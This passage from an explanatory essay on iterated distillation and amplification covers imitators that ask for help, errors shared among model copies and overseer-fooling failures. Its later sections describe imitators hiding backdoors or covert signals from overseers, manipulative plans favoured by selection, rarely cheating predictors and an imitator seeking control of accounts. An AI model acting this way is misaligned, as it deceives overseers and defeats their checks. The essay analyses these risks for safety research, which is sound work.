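3. Rank the models by weight. Treat a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
4. Take each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and use the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator.

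Suppose there are two actions and two plausible models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and asks for help the other 30%. If both models give the same probabilities, it doesn't ask. The weights change only when the demonstrator acts, so the imitator never counts its own choices as evidence of what the demonstrator knows.

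Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of possible actions, and w the starting weight of the model that describes the demonstrator correctly. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

This bound makes requests rare, as the previous section mentioned. The imitator may never stop asking, but the expected number of requests grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the limit on requests is only four times as high for a run eight times as long.

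The safety guarantee depends on the correct model remaining plausible throughout the run, which happens with probability at least 1 − α/w, or at least 99% if α is a hundredth of w. As long as it does, the imitator's own choices converge on the demonstrator's. An event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator itself never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take, as in the earlier example of the confidential file.

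In a small simulation, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three demanding clients, who would leave if the recommendations didn't suit them. The imitator considered about half a million possible demonstrators. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

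The proven bounds are far weaker than this result. If all the models in the simulation start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound on unlikely events would then be informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below e^(−10¹⁹). Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on α and w is a weakness and that better bounds may exist. Questioning the demonstrator many times at the start can help, because it raises the weight of the correct model before the imitator begins to act.

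The computation required is a more immediate obstacle. The imitator has to consult its list of models of the demonstrator at each step, and a realistic list would be enormous. There are more than 10³⁰ programs up to 100 bits long, and a program that describes a team of language models would be far longer. The list must also contain an exact model of the demonstrator, which is impossible if the imitator can't represent everything its team does.

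The earlier idea of replacing the list with a few separately trained models has some experimental support. Cohen and colleagues cite a study in which asking for help when such models disagreed made an imitator more robust. In another, the imitator kept asking until its estimated error was well below the level that first made it ask. It made more requests in total but interrupted the demonstrator less often. That could suit a team, which has to read the unfinished work each time it starts. But imitators that learn from the same records may all make the same mistake, and then there would be no disagreement to trigger a request for help.

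## How errors build up over repeated rounds

When the next team is made up of copies of an imitator, the imitator's mistakes enter that team's work, and the next imitator learns from that work. A mistake can therefore last through every later round, unlike the drift described in the previous section, which ends with the task in which it occurs.

Suppose each copy answers 1% of subquestions wrongly, and a task succeeds only if all 100 of its subquestions are answered correctly. If the mistakes are independent, the team succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An imitator that matches the team perfectly will have the same success rate.

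One remedy is to put each subquestion to three copies and take the majority answer. In the worst case, all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, so the vote fails whenever at least two of the three are wrong. If the copies make mistakes independently, the chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, and the whole task fails about 3% of the time.

Now suppose that half of the mistakes are shared, so that every copy gives the same wrong answer on 0.5% of subquestions. The vote removes nearly all the other mistakes but none of these, so the task fails about 40% of the time. Adding voters hardly helps, because the shared mistakes alone make the task fail 39% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

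The table shows three rounds of a simplified loop. Each team needs ten correct answers, imitation is perfect, and the tasks of one round become the subquestions of the next. The first model is wrong 1% of the time.

| How the team answers each subquestion | Error rate after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Vote of three, independent mistakes | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
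| Vote of three, half of mistakes shared | 5% | 24% | 83% |

Voting doesn't remove mistakes that the copies share, and each task has ten chances to include one. So voting can keep the error rate down over many rounds of this loop only if fewer than about one in ten mistakes is shared.

A real team might recover from some wrong answers, for example by noticing that a budget doesn't add up. But its copies receive new kinds of subquestion as the rounds go on. The overseer may ask a copy to schedule a meeting in round one, and to plan the merger of two departments by round four. If a tenth of the subquestions are of a new kind that copies get wrong 10% of the time, the average error rate rises from 1% to 1.9%. A task that needs ten correct answers then fails 17% of the time instead of 9.6%.

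The 2018 experiments provide little evidence about how errors build up over repeated rounds, because the algorithm that played the human never split a question wrongly. Christiano later funded a project to insert such mistakes, but the researcher left the field in 2020 after early tests on a very small model.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano gave the name reliability amplification to the problem of making a group of copies less likely to fail than one copy. He was thinking mainly of failures of alignment. Suppose a model behaves well almost always but has a small probability, ε, of working against its overseer. His proposal for a single decision was:

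1. Run three copies and let them discuss the decision.
2. Have each copy propose an action.
3. Have each copy vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If each of the three copies independently has an ε = 1% chance of going bad, two or more go bad about 0.03% of the time, and the method can't help in those cases. Exactly one goes bad about 2.9% of the time. If the two good copies can't tell a bad proposal from a good one, the group picks the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate is still about 1%. Any improvement therefore comes from the good copies' ability to recognise good actions.

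This is harder than voting on a sum because many questions have more than one good answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random, three copies will usually give three different answers, so there will be no majority. On long tasks, each copy may have its own plan. Choosing one copy's first step then commits the group to a plan the others can't continue, unless the copies first agree on a shared one. The method also assumes the copies are about equally capable, because a bad copy that is much more capable than the others could get a harmful proposal past them. Discussion takes time away from the task.

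Christiano hoped the two effects would balance. Delegation multiplies a small error rate by some constant, while a good vote roughly squares it, so voting removes more error than delegation adds if the error rate starts low enough. The middle row of the table shows this.

The argument assumes that failures occur at random, regardless of the question. But a model with a 1% error rate could instead fail every time on the same 1% of questions, and then every vote on those questions would fail too. Voting can even make errors more likely. If each copy has a 90% chance of giving the same wrong answer to a question, a majority of three gives it 97% of the time. Identical copies have the same weights and so the same blind spots. Running them with different random choices helps only with mistakes that depend on those choices.

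### How often copies make the same mistake

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much of a model's error its copies share. The researchers asked 15 openly available models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. Each model answered each question about 350 times, which let them separate the error common to all of a model's answers from the error that varied between answers.

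The common part accounted for a median of 91% of the variation in error. For N voters whose errors have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent voters is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 30 and ρ = 0.906, this is 1.1, so thirty copies are worth barely more than one. Teams of thirty had a median of 1.7% less error than a single copy. If the copies' errors had pointed in random directions on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

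Three rounds of debate made the copies' answers 93% less spread out but left their shared error practically unchanged. For IDA, this is worse than open disagreement, because the next imitator would train on a unanimous wrong answer with nothing in the example to suggest doubt.

Estimating quantities is an unusual task, and these models are small. But larger models also agree on wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times, and at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases. In those cases, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. The corresponding error rate was 36% in a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. Some of this agreement came from a habit of avoiding option D, and some of the official answers may be wrong.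 Even so, strong agreement among copies is weak evidence that they are right.

Developers could build the team from different models, but these also tend to fail together:

- *Forecasting.* *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- *Judging.* In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
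- *Estimating.* Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of identical copies in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

Correlation alone doesn't determine how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim with probability

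p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 10%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this probability from 4.2% to 3.3%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) observed about that drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. With classifiers that read the models' internal activity, shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate checker usually matters more than choosing one from another company.

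Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Developers ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models accept both, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the data. It can't expose models that accept the false claim and reject the true one. If developers used it to clean the team's work before each round, they would remove the contradictions but pass the consistent mistakes on to the next imitator.

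In theory, shared errors limit how much adding voters can help. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the vote share of any number of voters with correlation γ varies at least as much as that of 1/γ independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones by this measure. However, a large enough vote still finds the right answer if the shared influences never make a majority of voters likely to be wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. The fitted model also has an error rate that large committees can't get below, and it predicted losses on questions not used to fit it.

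### A million steps without an error

That exception can matter a great deal in practice. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting among copies to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million, and one wrong move spoils it. Their system gave each move to a separate call and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

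pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 99%, a lead of three votes would produce a perfect solution about 34% of the time, and a lead of four would do so 99% of the time. The system also discarded badly formatted answers instead of repairing them. A copy that gets the format wrong is often confused about the move too, and this confusion can spread to several copies at once.

The result shows that copies of one model can be extremely reliable when no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step. The researchers met that condition by using a puzzle with a known method and dividing it into the smallest possible steps. For open-ended work, someone has to decide how to divide the task, and a team might make the same bad decision every time.

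### A loop with nothing outside it

A vote compares copies only with each other, so it can't show that they are all wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who doubted that Christiano's scheme would work, illustrated the problem with an imaginary network that plays Go. The network makes somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. Developers train a second network to predict the state that the first reaches after 100 steps. They then run 200 more steps from the predicted state and train another network to predict the result.

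This won't necessarily produce an ever stronger player, even though the original network's moves were aimed at winning. Running the network for longer only brings its evaluations closer to the ones it eventually settles on. If it undervalues a certain sacrifice however long it runs, its successors will learn to reach the same low value in less time. Nothing in the training depends on who wins, so nothing corrects the error.

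AlphaGo Zero corrects its errors using the rules of Go, which determine who won each game. A comment on *Prize for probable problems*, a contest that Christiano ran in 2018 for arguments against his approach, points out that the calculation of the winner uses the whole board, is always correct and doesn't depend on the network being trained. A human overseer has none of these advantages. In a late round she relies on copies to tell her what a plan contains and what it would lead to, so her judgement depends on the models she is meant to be correcting. The commenter suggested removing some of these advantages from AlphaZero, a later version of the program, to see whether training became unstable.

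Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for as long as she likes. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face, even if they have only a short time for each piece of work. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would reduce the difficulty. But the scheme uses copies that work for about a day, and he doubted that many such copies could together understand something that none of them understood individually.

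The disagreement is partly about which questions more thought can settle. A mathematician who thinks for longer can often find her own mistake, but someone estimating how voters will react to a new tax may only become more certain of a wrong answer. Teams can use outside checks where these exist, as the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem did with proof-checking software. If a large team's final answer turns out to be wrong, the developers still have to work out which of its many subanswers caused the error.

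### What the loop selects for

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that the loop could go wrong even if distillation worked well. He first objects to the idea that each round "preserves" alignment. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can only sort messages, but that is little evidence of how it would behave if it could also send them. Similarly, even if A[n+1] were safe on every task that A[n] performed, developers would not know whether it would be safe with the harder tasks and wider powers of the next round.

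He also warns that the overseer's choices can favour manipulation without anyone intending it. Suppose she asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as she sees one she likes. The next imitator learns to produce plans she accepts quickly, whether because they are good or because they are persuasive. For example, suppose one plan in 1,000 is manipulative at first, and she is ten times as likely to accept a manipulative plan as an honest one. If each imitator reproduces the accepted plans, the odds of manipulation increase tenfold every round. About half the plans are manipulative after three rounds, and 91% after four.

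Looking for corrupted copies doesn't necessarily solve this, because it also rewards copies that only appear honest. The human overseer can also cause problems. If she distrusts the people directing later teams, she might use her copies to find arguments that would sway them, perhaps with good intentions, and distillation would pass that skill on. Armstrong describes the whole process as "a random walk in the space of minds", because each round applies an imperfect local test and none includes a check on where the process ends up.

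One reader replied that Christiano doesn't expect each model to have a full set of human values. He wants it to be corrigible, which here means trying to help the user and to keep the user in control. Small errors might then get corrected, since a corrigible model would help people find its faults. The reader added that this tolerance of errors might be an illusion. If this tolerance exists, it would make the walk less random, but the selection described above would work against it, because a manipulative plan takes control away from the user while appearing to help.

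### Security amplification

Some failures occur only on particular inputs. Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for making such inputs harder to find. One of his examples is a model that fails badly whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Every copy has the same weakness, so a vote among copies also fails if they have all read the phrase.

Christiano proposed a method called meta-execution, in which no copy sees the whole input. One copy might see a single word and answer questions about it, while others work with descriptions such as "the claim that X isn't doing Y". An attacker would then have to get the team to produce the dangerous phrase. By distilling the protected team and repeating the process, Christiano hoped to remove the weaknesses inherited from the human a few at a time. Any weaknesses introduced by the training would remain.

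A comment by eric_langlois, which won $3,000 in Christiano's contest, explains why this may be harder than it looks. Meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that with the right arrangement of steps it can run any computer program. A team flexible enough to answer general questions could probably also run a program that an attacker had hidden in its input. Each copy would carry out a small, harmless-looking step, while the team as a whole did what the attacker wanted. Attackers already do something similar to ordinary software with return-oriented programming, in which they make a program run pieces of its existing code in a harmful order.

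William Saunders strengthened the argument by pointing out that copies that see only fragments are less able to recognise an attack. Protecting each copy in this way can therefore make the team less secure, and it weakens any hope developers might have that such inputs, though they exist, are hard to find. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

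### Repeated training on model outputs

Researchers have also studied models trained on the outputs of earlier models, with no team to improve those outputs. In the best-known result, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that these models first lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually produce a narrow, distorted version of it. They called this model collapse.

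Sampling alone can cause the first stage. Suppose one training example in 1,000 shows a rare but important behaviour, such as refusing an unusual kind of fraud. If the next model trains on 1,000 outputs of a perfect imitator, there is a 37% chance that none shows the behaviour. If none does, a model that only reproduces its data will never show it either. Over ten rounds, the chance of losing the behaviour rises to about 84%.

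Keeping the original data prevents much of the damage. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models collapsed when each generation's outputs replaced the earlier data. When they added the outputs to the earlier data instead, the error stayed bounded in their mathematical analysis, and the models in their experiments did not collapse.

IDA differs from these experiments because the team is supposed to improve the data before each new model trains on it. That makes collapse less likely on questions that the team handles well, but the team can't restore a rare behaviour if none of its members shows it any more. Keeping old data is also less simple in IDA, because the oldest answers come from the weakest teams. The 2018 system replaced its old answers with new ones. A compromise would be to keep the human's decisions and a set of rare, important cases, and have each new team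 answer the other questions again.

The improvement from a team may also run out. Voting relies on differences between a model's attempts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that voting once raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points without any training, but it also cites a 2025 result by Costello and colleagues that voting adds less and less as a model improves through repeated training on its own work. This is partly a sign of success, since the model now gives on its first attempt the answer that a vote would have chosen, but it also leaves the next team with less to teach. Splitting the problem or using tools could still help at that point, because neither depends on the copies disagreeing.

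## How exact an imitation must be to stay safe

The argument for copying a trustworthy team is simplest when the copy is perfect. If a person would never sabotage her own work, a system that always does exactly what she would do won't sabotage it either. But real imitators make mistakes, so Christiano's argument must also hold for imperfect copies.

In 2018, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated how exact an imitation must be to stay safe. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* gives his objections with Christiano's replies in between. Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that an exact imitation of a human has exactly the human's alignment, which isn't true of a system trained to win the human's approval. Yudkowsky was more or less willing to give Christiano almost unlimited power, expecting him to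 hand it back.

But a team of trustworthy copies isn't always trustworthy. If each copy does a small sum for a weapon design, none of them knows there is anything to object to. Their good intentions are therefore subject to the same doubt Yudkowsky raised about their understanding, which was whether copies working for a day could together understand what none of them understands alone. He imagined copies that know only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced way of training neural networks, without running a larger program that they don't understand.

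Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a team of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever a judge will approve. He wants to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out a harmful search together. Whether a team can become more capable without such a search depends on how well hard thinking divides into parts, and he hoped experiments would settle this question.

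### Checking for X and only X

Suppose you ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. You can run the program on thousands of scrambled cubes, count its moves, and train the AI to do well on this test. But the program could solve every cube and pass the test while also using the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals.

Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. A test can confirm that a program produces X, the result you want, but no similar test can confirm that it does nothing else, because you would have to think of every harmful extra, Y, in advance. If you check for phone signals, the program could send its message by varying the speed of the computer's fan. A careless developer can train on the test for X right away, while a careful one has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this general kind could plausibly add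 two years to developing a safe system.

An exact imitation avoids the problem. If an honest programmer wouldn't hide a transmitter in her program, her exact copy won't either, and nobody has to list the things that might be hidden.

Christiano agreed, but he thought perfect imitation was implausible and didn't plan to rely on it. He also described the cause differently. In his account, training selects the model only for X but might produce one that pursues Y for its own reasons. In the online discussion of *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, one reader suggested rewarding the AI according to a model of everything people value, including their dislike of hidden transmitters. That could work only if that model was very accurate, and it would still have to detect the transmitter to give the program a low score.

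### Three ways to be nearly right

Yudkowsky's answer to how fast the protection disappears is that it depends on the kind of inexactness. He compared three kinds.

Numerical closeness between an imitator's outputs and its demonstrator's guarantees very little. Changing ten characters in a 10,000-character program could disable its password check. If something intelligent chooses which characters to change, a small distance offers almost no protection. Distance between probabilities has a similar weakness, as the earlier confidential-file example showed. An imitator only 0.001 nats from its demonstrator could still send the file one time in a thousand.

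An imitator could instead behave exactly as the original person would with an IQ five points lower. Her program might take 30 moves to solve a cube that she would have solved in 20, or crash on some cubes. It wouldn't contain a transmitter, because a slightly less intelligent version of an honest programmer has no more reason to build one than the original did. Yudkowsky considered this a pretty good guarantee, provided that we know this is the *only* difference. We can't learn that from the usual training losses, which penalise departures from the examples but don't control which kinds remain. For instance, the students that Kim and colleagues trained on overconfident answers lost the habit of checking their work, which is a change in character as well as skill.

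The third kind of imitator passes a Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from a person. This protects only against faults the judge would notice. But Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that a model can hide a secret message in an image, or a security flaw in a program, so that even a superintelligent overseer couldn't find it by inspecting the output.

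One reader of the exchange thought Yudkowsky's third case was too pessimistic, because disguising a harmful plan as a good one is different from making small undetectable errors. The reader argued that if Christiano wouldn't disguise such a plan, doing so would be a large error that a very faithful imitation of him wouldn't make. This is reasonable if "faithful" means that the imitation has his motives. But if it means only that the imitation sounds like him to a judge, a large error in motive could go unnoticed.

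### Why exact imitation may be too much to ask

Developers could try to avoid all three cases by making the imitation exact, but Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation is harder than outperforming the original. It would be easier to build a Go program that could beat Shusaku, a famous nineteenth-century player, than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A reader named Eli explained in notes on the exchange that there are many ways to be as good as someone at a task but very few ways to be indistinguishable from them.

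By this argument, an AI that could imitate a person exactly would need all of that person's abilities as well as its own, so it would probably be more intelligent than any human. Developers would need this AI before the scheme could begin, which means they would be using a dangerous AI to build a safe one. If they knew how to make it imitate people faithfully, they could probably use the same knowledge to align a powerful AI directly. If they didn't, others might build dangerous AI while they were still learning how.

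They would also have to tightly contain an AI they didn't trust. Yudkowsky thought they couldn't let it choose which questions to ask people, because it might use the questions to influence them. It would have to learn from fixed examples. This rules out the earlier remedy of letting an uncertain imitator ask for help, and makes distribution shift harder to correct.

A looser imitation doesn't need such a powerful AI, but the argument that it is safe may no longer hold. Yudkowsky suspected that developers would have to loosen it so much that the imitator was no longer very intelligent, no longer human, or no longer known to be aligned. Even people with an IQ of 90 who work for a single day would be hard to copy, because the copies would have to stay sensible and decent as parts of an enormous, strange bureaucracy. In later rounds, the imitator also has to copy whole teams.

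The first half of this dilemma assumes that all the difficulty arrives at once. Christiano expects capability to increase gradually, so developers could train each system with help from a slightly less capable one. He conceded that exact imitation was too hard and responded to the second half.

### Errors that cost skill but not alignment

Christiano expects the imitators to "mess up all over the place", but he wants to arrange things so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". For example, a clumsy assistant might book the wrong hotel, but she wouldn't secretly sell your travel plans. Amplification then has to make up for the lost skill by combining many copies of the imitator.

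Christiano proposed making errors harmless by checking for harmful side effects in two ways. One is informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer judges the imitator's action with insight into the reasoning behind it. In IDA, the overseer would be a team of earlier copies.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why greater intelligence isn't enough. Suppose agent A chooses an action y, whose true value is U(y), and overseer B scores it B(y). If A tries to get the highest score, it will choose the best action only if B's scores are efficient estimates relative to A, meaning that A can't predict when B will be wrong. For example, suppose A can write a safe program worth 8 or a faster one with a hidden flaw worth −100. If B misses the flaw, it may score them 8 and 9, and A will write the flawed one.

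B can miss the flaw even if B is more intelligent than A, because A may know something about how it made the program that no one can work out from the program alone. Someone who multiplies two huge primes knows the factors, but a much better mathematician who sees only the product may never find them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a random number generator that looked elegant and well designed. The US standards agency approved it, and years later it turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor for the National Security Agency.

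If B could follow A's reasoning, it would see the flaw and score the program −100. To do that, B would have to understand something about how A's mind is built, according to the LessWrong page *informed oversight*. Christiano suggested having the agent share some weights with a second model that explains the agent's actions, but it isn't clear what would guarantee that these explanations are complete. Written reasoning helps only if the imitator produces it, and imitators trained on answers alone often don't.

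The other way is to look for situations in which the imitator would behave badly, or to prove that there are none. Christiano hoped to do this with adversarial training, mathematical verification and tools for understanding a model's internals. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested adversarial training on a filter meant to block text in which someone gets injured. The researchers gave people a tool for finding passages that fooled the filter, then trained the filter on those passages. This was a useful test of searching for rare failures, but people can tell whether a passage describes an injury, whereas the X-and-only-X problem concerns failures they might not recognise even after finding them.

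Christiano said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either informed oversight or reliability proved impossible. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was somewhat optimistic about oversight with strong tools for reading a model's internals, but much less so if it also needed mathematical verification, which he doubted could scale that far.

Another reader thought the standard might be easier to meet than Yudkowsky feared. If imitators only need to be helpful, avoid catastrophes and accept correction, they don't have to copy every human value, which leaves "significant wiggle room for imperfect imitation". The reader compared this to people sincerely trying to help aliens whose culture they barely understand. The helpers would make mistakes, but they could probably recognise most actions that would destroy the aliens. They might still manipulate the aliens by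 accident. The argument also assumes that the helpers are sincere, and an inexact imitator might not be.

### Catching a predictor that rarely cheats

Yudkowsky also asked how developers could get a faithful imitation from AIs they don't trust. In earlier conversations, Christiano had suggested training a million varied predictors of what a person would do, hoping that at least one was faithful. When they disagreed, developers would ask a real person and reject the predictors that had predicted badly.

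In a calculation by Yudkowsky, a team exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a bad predictor targets a billion of them. For each target, the predictor shifts one millionth of its probability from messages a person might really send to a harmful one. About 1,000 harmful messages would get through.

Whenever developers test a targeted message against a real person, the bad predictor will have given the person's actual message slightly too little probability. After n tests, its odds compared with a faithful predictor have fallen by a factor of

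(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

After a million tests, this is 1/e, or about 0.37. To reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the bad predictor, developers need 1,000,000 × ln 1,000 tests, or about 6.9 million. Yudkowsky rounded this to seven million.

He doubled the figure because some bad predictors will be lucky. Suppose a million of them each bet on a random guess about ten coin flips. About a thousand will guess all ten correctly and gain odds of roughly 1,000 to 1 over the faithful predictor, which gave every outcome an equal chance. Developers must cancel that advantage before they can reach 1,000 to 1 in the other direction, so they need evidence of a million to one, or about 14 million tests. Under a stricter standard, which reduces the combined weight of all million bad predictors to a thousandth of the faithful one's, they would need 1,000,000 × ln 10⁹, or about 21 million tests.

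Each test takes a person a day, so 14 million tests would occupy a million people for two weeks. Yudkowsky suspected, but wasn't sure, that developers would need that many tests for *each* bad predictor. One human answer can count against every predictor that targets the same message, but predictors with different targets need separate tests. Testing a million predictors with different targets would take 14 trillion days of work, or nearly five years for everyone on Earth.

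These figures assume that developers know which messages to test. Only one message in a million is a target, so testing messages at random would take about seven trillion tests to reach even the first 1,000 to 1. Yudkowsky imagined finding the disagreements by comparing complete tables of every possible message and its probability, but those tables would be impossibly large. He acknowledged that he might be missing a mathematical trick.

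Christiano replied that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of tests per bad predictor should be enough. He considered this a tricky mathematical problem but not a frightening one. The claim would clearly hold if people always gave the same answer to the same question and each predictor had to name that answer, because one test would then eliminate at least one predictor whenever two disagreed. But people's answers vary, and Cohen and colleagues point out that this randomness makes it impossible to eliminate a predictor after a single wrong prediction.

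Their own imitator rarely asked for help in simulation, but none of the candidate models was trying to cheat, and the proven limit on requests is far too loose to settle the question. Christiano's constant remains a conjecture, as does the idea that the group would contain a faithful predictor. Christiano later came to doubt that a million would be enough.

Yudkowsky also said he saw no way to make the scheme work for imperfect imitations. Suppose an honest but slightly inaccurate predictor is 0.01 nats from the person on each message. Its odds fall by a factor of e every 100 tests, while the cheat's odds take a million tests to fall by the same factor. The tests would reject the honest predictor and keep the cheat.

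### Combining predictors without finding the cheat

Kalai and colleagues offer a partial way around both the tables and the tests. A language model can calculate the probability of any particular text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without listing all the alternatives. Their method, consensus sampling, uses this to release only texts that several models might have written:

1. Choose one of k models at random and have it write a text.
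2. Have every model calculate the probability that it would have written that text.
3. Release the text with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the text fails, try again, up to R times. If every attempt fails, give no answer.

The probability of a harmful output is then at most R times the average for the s safest models, and developers don't need to know which models those are. Suppose two of five models give a harmful message a probability of one in a million, and the other three give it one in a trillion. Choosing a model at random would send the message about once in 2.5 million attempts. With s = 3 and up to ten tries, consensus sampling sends it at most once in 100 billion.

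However, the method often gives no answer when the safe models would write different things. If Z is the overlap between the models' probabilities and R is the number of tries, it gives no answer with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. With ten tries, this is 11% for an overlap of 20% and 90% for an overlap of 1%. Even harmless language models may overlap very little. Each released text can also leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information. With 15 tries, this is 4 bits, so 14 texts could be enough to leak a 16-digit card number.

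Consensus sampling also doesn't solve Yudkowsky's original case, in which only one predictor in a million might be faithful. With s = 1 the safety bound still holds, but a single bad model can make the system return no output. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), considers groups of mostly safe models and proposes using the record of failed attempts to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

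### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky ended with what would make him take the scheme seriously. He wrote D for the amount of imperfection it allows. A D-imitation is an imitation of a person with that much imperfection, and a DD-imitation is an equally imperfect imitation of a team of D-imitations. He wanted to believe all of the following:

1. Developers can build AIs able to learn D-imitations and DD-imitations before some other, unaligned AI destroys the world.
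2. Both kinds of imitation robustly preserve the goodness of the people they copy.
3. Teams of D-imitations are capable enough to perform a pivotal act, which is one that decisively improves the world's chances of surviving AI, and the members' alignment carries over to the team. Both must remain true after another round of imperfect imitation.
4. Developers can either trust a single AI to imitate faithfully or combine mostly untrustworthy ones. A method for combining them should need no giant tables, rely on about 100 trusted people or at most millions of samples, and use about 20 times the computation of a single AI, not a million times.

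The first condition is partly met. Language models learn to imitate human writing, and *AgentArk* trained models to imitate teams of models. But Yudkowsky gave no value for D, so we can't tell from these results whether the imitations are close enough.

Christiano predicted in 2018 that good demonstrations of people splitting up tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation would probably appear within one or two years. Two years later he said they hadn't, and that progress was much slower than he had hoped. A team of a thousand agents has since proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which shows that a large team can do very advanced work. But the agents began with far more than arithmetic, and proof-checking software made their result trustworthy, so the project didn't test whether the members' good intentions carried over to the team.

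Consensus sampling meets part of the fourth condition because it needs no giant tables and no new human samples once the models exist. With five models and ten tries, it uses up to about 50 times the computation of one model. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's limit than a factor of a million is, but Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Developers would still need to start with several safe models.

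Researchers have tested the second condition least. The distillation experiments described so far measured accuracy, success at tasks or distance from a teacher. An imitator can do well on all of these and still betray its user on rare occasions. To test the condition, researchers would need a team whose intentions they had good reason to trust. They would then have to put its imitator in situations where it could gain by betraying its user, including some that never came up in training.

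## Goals the imitator may acquire in training

Training adjusts the imitator's weights to bring its outputs closer to the team's, but it doesn't determine why the imitator produces those outputs. Suppose a team handles a company's invoices and never pays a false one. One imitator might reject false invoices because it has learned to work out what the team would do. Another might have the goal of keeping its access to the company's accounts, and reject false invoices because paying one would end that access. Both have the same training loss, and they start to behave differently only when the second gets a chance to take permanent control of the accounts.

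The second imitator is an example of inner misalignment, in which a trained model pursues a goal other than the one its training objective expressed. Hubinger separates this from outer misalignment, where the objective itself is wrong. For an imitator, outer alignment depends on whether the team is worth copying, and inner alignment depends on whether the imitator is trying to copy it. The X-and-only-X problem concerned harmful extras in an output, but a model with the wrong goal may not yet have produced any faulty output.

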